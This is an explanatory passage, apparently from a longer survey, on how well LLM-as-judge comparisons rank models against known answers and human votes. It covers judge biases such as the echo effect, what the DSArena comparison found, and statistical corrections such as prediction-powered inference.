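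Weighting can also strengthen a shared bias. Suppose two judges on a panel have the length bias from the opening example, and a third correctly treats the three models as equal. If the judges count equally, A beats B 63% of the time. Qian and colleagues' method would give the third judge no weight, because its even verdicts don't follow the common ranking, and A's win rate over B would return to 69%. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without known answers, no method can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

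## Comparisons with known answers and human rankings

Model rankings can be checked against outside criteria such as known answers and human rankings. Known answers can show when a majority is biased and a minority is correct, because anyone can count which models get more questions right. A human ranking can show whether an automated judge agrees with people, but not whether the people are right.

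### Ranking by accuracy without the answers

The most direct test so far is Remeli and Hardt's *Correct Looks Better* (2026), which used five benchmarks with known answers and hid those answers from the judge. MMLU Pro and GPQA Diamond are difficult multiple-choice exams, GSM8K covers school mathematics, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) contains a mix of reasoning tasks, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions. Remeli and Hardt removed the options from the multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers.

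The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It saw two answers to the same question and picked the one it was more confident was correct. Remeli and Hardt fitted Bradley-Terry scores to these picks and compared the ranking with the order of the models by accuracy. As a baseline, they had the same judge grade each answer on its own, again without the known answer. This table counts the model pairs that each method put in the wrong order, worked out from the reported values of Kendall's tau:

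| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Misordered pairs, pairwise judging | Misordered pairs, direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 492 | 12 | 4 of 66 (6%) | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 126 | 10 | 4 of 45 (8.9%) | 3 |
| GSM8K | 1,318 | 27 | 26 of 351 (7.4%) | about 16 |
| BBH | 4,583 | 13 | 6 of 78 (7.7%) | 4 |
| SimpleQA | 500 | 11 | 11 of 55 (20%) | 21 (38.2%) |

Pairwise judging came close to the accuracy ranking on the first four benchmarks. The paper's abstract gives a Spearman rank correlation above 0.9 for all five, but the body correctly limits this to four. On the fifth, SimpleQA, 11 of the 55 pairs among the 11 models were reversed, so the Spearman correlation can't be higher than 0.87. In their conference slides, Remeli and Hardt also give a Kendall's tau above 0.79 for all benchmarks, but 0.79 is the average of the five, and SimpleQA's is 0.56.

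Direct grading did slightly better on the first four benchmarks and needed only one judgment per answer, while pairwise judging used about two to five times as many. The evidence for pairwise judging therefore comes from SimpleQA, where the judge could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself. Its pairwise ranking was still 2.6 standard errors better than an unrelated one by Kendall's formula, compared with only 1.0 for the ranking from its direct grades.

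Results from the other judges on SimpleQA are more mixed:

| Judge | Its own accuracy on SimpleQA | Kendall's tau, pairwise | Kendall's tau, direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 |

Pairwise judging beat direct grading for three of the four weak judges. But tau between unrelated rankings of 11 models has a standard error of about 0.23, so the pairwise rankings from Gemma and Phi-4 were hardly better than chance.

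Gemma marked 91% of attempted answers as correct, which makes it a poor grader. Its direct grades still ranked the models well because its few "incorrect" marks went mostly to the worst models.

The comparison on SimpleQA is also slightly uneven. Some Claude models declined to answer 36% to 62% of the questions. Remeli and Hardt left those answers out of the pairwise comparisons, but the direct grader had to recognize them itself. Phi-4 marked 77% of declined answers as wrong. This penalized models for admitting that they didn't know, which explains Phi-4's negative correlation. Part of the pairwise method's advantage may therefore come from leaving out declined answers.

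### How a weak judge can find the right order

A judge doesn't need to know many answers to rank models by accuracy. Suppose model A answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 550. Questions that both get right add equally to both totals, so the questions only A gets right must outnumber those only B gets right by 50. For example, A might be the only one right on 230 questions, and B on 180.

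A perfect judge would give A 230 of these 410 comparisons. A judge that picks the correct answer only 70% of the time would give A 215 and B 195 on average. The lead shrinks from 50 to 20, but A stays in front. In general, a judge that is right with probability $q$ on such pairs gives A an expected lead of

$$(2q-1)(n_A - n_B)$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of correct answers. Any $q$ above one half preserves the order, provided that $q$ is the same for every model. Direct grading has no such protection when the judge is more lenient towards one model's answers than another's.

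The comparison is weakest on the other 590 questions, where both answers are right or both are wrong. If the judge picks at random on these, A's expected lead is still 20, but the extra chance variation means B would come out ahead in about one run of 1,000 comparisons in four, compared with one in seven if the judge saw only the 410. If the judge instead likes B's style and picks B in 52% of the 590, this slight bias raises B's expected total to 502 and lowers A's to 498, even though A is five points more accurate.

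### When both answers are right or both are wrong

The 590 in this example is realistic, since about 58% of the comparisons that Remeli and Hardt collected were of this kind. That makes the accuracy of the rankings surprising. When they refitted the scores using only these comparisons, the average Kendall's tau fell from 0.80 to 0.68, which means that about 16% of model pairs were in the wrong order, compared with half if the winners were chosen at random. The more accurate model tended to win even when its answer was no more correct than the other model's.

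Keeping only the comparisons in which exactly one answer was right lowered the share of misordered pairs from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BBH. This would be expected if the other comparisons mostly add noise. A tester can't use this filter in practice because it requires knowing the right answers.

Remeli and Hardt traced part of the extra signal to what they call echo. Some models keep going after their final answer, either repeating it or inventing further questions and answering those. On BBH, another AI model detected echo in 65% of the answers, with rates from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for the tiny Qwen3 0.6B. In nearly half of the comparisons where both answers were right or both were wrong, exactly one of the two answers contained echo.

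To test whether echo changes the verdict, they took BBH comparisons in which neither answer had it and appended the question and answer three more times to one of them. The judge here was o3:

| Answers shown to the judge | Share of verdicts for answer A |
|---|---|
| Both original | 65% |
| Echo added to A | 29% |
| Echo added to B | 81% |

A did 52 percentage points worse when the echo was moved from B to A. In the 108 comparisons where exactly one answer was correct, the difference was only 7 points. Its confidence interval included zero but also reached 21 points, so a moderate effect is still possible in those comparisons.

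Echo is a matter of presentation, but in this group of models it was correlated with wrong answers, so a judge that penalized it tended to favor the more accurate model. Echo would be useless for ranking models that all stop when their answer is complete, as today's leading models generally do. The judge would have to rely on other differences between equally correct answers, and those may not correlate with accuracy.

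Remeli and Hardt also corrected the scores for the two best-known judge biases. They added answer length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model, much as Arena's style control does, and a term for answers from the judge's own family. The corrections slightly improved the rank correlation on some benchmarks, including MMLU Pro, and otherwise changed little. This shows that these biases were too small, or too similar across the models, to reorder many of them, though Remeli and Hardt don't conclude that the judges were unbiased. The correction would have missed a bias towards anything else, but such a bias would have made the rankings disagree with accuracy, and on four benchmarks little disagreement remained.

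### Limits of the accuracy test

The models in this study were easier to rank than those at the top of a leaderboard. They ranged from Qwen3 0.6B to Claude Opus 4, and Remeli and Hardt removed models until no two were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. This excluded 13% to 29% of the models, depending on the benchmark.

They repeated the analysis without this filter on GSM8K, where it had removed the most models. The number of models rose from 27 to 41, and Kendall's tau fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. This is reassuring about the overall figure but is little evidence about close pairs. Adding 14 models to 27 creates 469 new pairs, and most of them can be far apart, since a model needed only one close neighbor to be filtered out. Even if the judge had ordered the closest pairs at random, tau might not have changed any more than it did.

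The accuracy ranking also has errors. GPQA Diamond had only 126 questions, so two models could pass the filter with scores just two questions apart. If each model correctly answered about 19 questions that the other missed, chance would typically shift the difference between their scores by six questions. Some of the four misordered pairs on that benchmark may therefore be mistakes in the accuracy ranking. The accuracy figures for multiple-choice benchmarks also come from the original format with options, while the judge compared free-form answers. A model that is good at eliminating options could rank higher on accuracy than in the judge's comparisons. For these reasons, Remeli and Hardt regard their correlations as conservative.

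All five benchmarks have checkable answers, and the judge had instructions to assess correctness. Arena voters get no such instructions, and many of their prompts have no correct answer. Remeli and Hardt leave open whether the result extends to those prompts.

They also didn't test models optimized to win comparisons. This could matter a lot because optimization can strengthen the cues that judges use without improving the accuracy that usually goes with them. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues described earlier, training on Arena data doubled a model's win rate on an Arena-style benchmark but had little benefit elsewhere.

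The choice of ranking method mattered less than the factors above. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the average Kendall's tau was 0.79 for Bradley-Terry scores and 0.77 for raw win rates. Elo ratings, which depend on the order of the comparisons, had the lowest average at 0.72.

### The same agreement, different rankings

Most judge evaluations score a judge by how often it picks the same answer as a person. Brocai and Becker argue that this score can mislead because it counts every pair equally, while a ranking depends much more on some pairs than on others.

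Two judges can get the same number of pairs right and still produce rankings of different quality. Suppose four texts have the correct order A, B, C, D, and each judge compares all six pairs once and gets four right. The first judge reverses the neighboring pairs A–B and C–D. Counting wins gives the order B, A, D, C, which has a Spearman correlation of 0.6 with the correct one. The second judge reverses A–C and A–D, so B and C have two wins each, A and D have one each, and the correlation is zero. Errors between distant texts can do more damage because they can move texts past the ones in between, while an error between neighbors does little more than swap them.

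Brocai and Becker tested the argument in a simulation. They drew each text's strength from a bell curve and generated human choices with Bradley-Terry probabilities. They then created judges that each agreed with exactly 60% of those choices and differed only in where their disagreements fell. The more a judge's disagreements fell on pairs of texts far apart in strength, the worse its ranking matched the true one. This is partly because a human choice between two nearly equal texts is close to random, so disagreeing with it is hardly a mistake. The differences between judges shrank when overall agreement was higher, and when judges chose at random on close pairs instead of being set to disagree.

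For the tests with real judges described earlier, teachers had compared the school texts in pairs and picked the one students would find easier to understand, and raters had scored the tenth-grade essays from 1 to 6. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini kept their verdicts about equally often when the two texts swapped positions (78% and 80%), but mini's ranking was closer to the human one, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.69 for nano. On the essays, nano kept its verdicts more often than mini, but their rankings matched the human one equally well.

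Consistency on distant pairs was the best predictor of ranking accuracy, but this finding rests on only 12 data points. The points are also not fully independent, because two judges come from each of three families. With so few points, even a real correlation of 0.56 between consistency on all pairs and ranking accuracy would often fail to reach significance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that distant pairs are informative than that the usual measures are useless.

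Brocai and Becker used the human ratings to decide which pairs were distant, so a tester without a human ranking can't calculate the measure the same way.

Both collections come from education, and Brocai and Becker note that the findings may not carry over to leaderboards. They chose school texts because each one has its own human rating. Even these ratings measure students' understanding only indirectly, because they are teachers' opinions of what students will understand.

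### People and judges on the same 500 comparisons

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of judges with nearly equal agreement but quite different rankings. DSArena is a site where people upload their own data and a question about it. Two AI agents each produce a full analysis, usually a report with figures and tables, and the user votes without knowing which models produced the analyses. In four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first, 133 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

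The researchers then showed 500 of these comparisons to three automated judges and fitted a separate ranking to each judge's verdicts:

| Judge | Agreement with the human vote | Rank correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.643 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.538 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.455 |

The table resembles Brocai and Becker's simulation, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Two unrelated rankings of 12 models correlate beyond ±0.59 about 5% of the time, so only the first judge clearly did better than chance. The differences between the three judges are well within the margin of error. The human ranking is also uncertain, because its 500 votes average fewer than eight per pair of models.

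The low agreement is more informative, because noise in the human votes can't fully explain it. The judges read both reports and matched about 67% of the votes. Based on the fitted scores from all 2,038 votes, always picking the higher-ranked model without reading either report would match about 74% if all pairs met equally often. The judges must therefore have been looking for something different than the human voters were.

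Sun and colleagues found several systematic differences between people's choices and the judges'. People chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, while the judges did so 56.7% of the time on average. People also had a stronger preference for reports with more pages. The judges more often favored the agent that had made more tool calls (67.9%, against 60.6% for people) or generated more files (71.7% against 64.9%). In their explanations, the judges emphasized validation and statistical support.

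In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges picked the more correct one 68% to 78% of the time, while people picked it in 15 of the 37 comparisons (40.5%). But "more correct" was the judges' own opinion, so they tended to agree with it, and nobody checked the analyses against known results. Fifteen of 37 is also compatible with an even split, so these results don't establish that people chose attractive charts over correct analysis.

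DSArena therefore has two rankings that disagree and no criterion that could show which is closer to the truth. The human votes are the right standard for a company choosing an agent that its analysts will like, but they may not be for a company that will act on the results without reading them closely. Users also voted for different reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first among votes where the user cited accuracy, while Claude Opus 5 ranked first where the user cited completeness or better charts.

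### Correcting a judge with a few human votes

If human preference is the standard, a tester can use a small number of human votes to correct a large number of automated verdicts. Suppose an automated judge picks model A over model B in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. People have voted on 500 of those comparisons, and in that subset the judge picked A 61% of the time while people picked A 54% of the time. The judge seems to overrate A by 7 points, so the corrected estimate of A's win rate is 53%.

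This is the idea behind *prediction-powered inference*. The general form of the estimate is

$$\hat p = h_n - \lambda\,(j_n - j_N)$$

where $h_n$ and $j_n$ are the human and judge win rates on the small set, $j_N$ is the judge's win rate on the large one, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the judge. The example used $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is simply the human result, 54%. The judge's bias cancels for any fixed $\lambda$, because it affects $j_n$ and $j_N$ equally on average.

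In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) extended this to whole rankings. They estimate every model's average win rate in this way, with its uncertainty, and then give each model a range of possible ranks. If the data can't distinguish a model from two others, its range might be third to fifth.

They first tested the method on simulated votes for eight models whose true ranks were known. The ranges were meant to contain all eight true ranks at least 90% of the time. Ranges based only on 50,000 automated verdicts did so 38% of the time when the judge's win rates differed from the human ones by up to 5 percentage points before rescaling, 13% of the time when they differed by up to 10 points, and never when they differed by up to 30. As in Messing's experiment, a large number of verdicts gave narrow ranges in the wrong place. With the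 correction, the ranges contained all the true ranks more often as the number of human votes grew.

Chatzi and colleagues also ranked 12 models using 6,336 real human votes from Chatbot Arena, then tried to recover that ranking from GPT-4's verdicts on the same comparisons. With GPT-4 alone, the most likely rank was wrong for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. Adding 990 human votes reduced this to 3. Much of the improvement probably came from the human votes, since the ranges of plausible ranks based on those 990 votes alone were only somewhat wider. Verdicts from Claude 3 Opus also helped narrow the ranges, but those from GPT-3.5 did not.

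The gain is limited because it depends on how well the judge predicts individual votes. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, show that with the best weight and plenty of automated verdicts, the share of human votes saved is $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human votes. If both sides split their choices about evenly and agree in a share $a$ of comparisons, the correlation is $2a - 1$:

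| Agreement with human votes | Human votes saved | Value of 1,000 human votes with the judge's help |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 1,042 |
| 67% | 12% | 1,131 |
| 75% | 25% | 1,333 |
| 82% | 41% | 1,694 |

A judge like those on DSArena would therefore save about one human vote in eight. Zhou and colleagues found similar savings in practice, up to 12.2% with ready-made judges and up to 24.8% after training the judge on earlier human votes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, which in its tests made the human sample as informative as one about 1.5 times its size. Reaching 0.4 requires about 82% agreement by the formula above. Even Messing's panel of three judges and five wordings agreed with Arena voters only 72.5% of the time.

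For a judge this weak, with 67% agreement, the best weight $\lambda$ is about one third. Trusting the judge fully, with $\lambda = 1$, would make the estimate less precise than using the human votes alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares a human-only estimate with one that uses a different correction, based on how often a judge agrees with people when they prefer each side. The corrected estimate is better for some true win rates but not for others.

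Chatzi and colleagues assume that the human votes are a random sample, which adaptive pairing violates. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption. Its method applies the correction described earlier to the human votes and gives the judge a separate weight for each pair of models. If the judge predicts votes well for some pairs and badly for others, its predictions affect the scores only for the pairs where they help. With many votes, the overall variance of the scores is never larger than with the human votes alone.

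Arena's October 2026 mathematics leaderboard gave its top model a range of possible ranks from 1 to 29. Sargent and colleagues haven't shown how much their method would narrow that range. They tested it on simulated data and on a public dataset with partly simulated votes, where it separated more models than human votes alone did. In the simulations, showing expensive models less often could also cut a site's costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

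They also prove that if the site gradually stops asking people about a pair, no well-behaved method can keep estimating that pair's win rate with the usual precision, however many automated verdicts it has. The exception would be a judge that reproduced every individual vote, which is impossible when people disagree about the same two answers. The method also requires every pair to keep some minimum chance of appearing. This rules out models that Arena no longer shows, so their scores would have to come from older votes.

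All these corrections move the ranking towards whatever the small sample measures. Correcting DSArena's judges with its users' votes would make the result reflect those users' liking for figures. To estimate correctness, a tester would replace the votes with experts' checks of a sample of the answers. The same limits would apply to the judge. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, added GPT-4o-mini's labels to 200 answers that people had checked. The judge accepted too many wrong answers, and the study concludes that a large volume of such labels can't replace even a modest amount of human checking.
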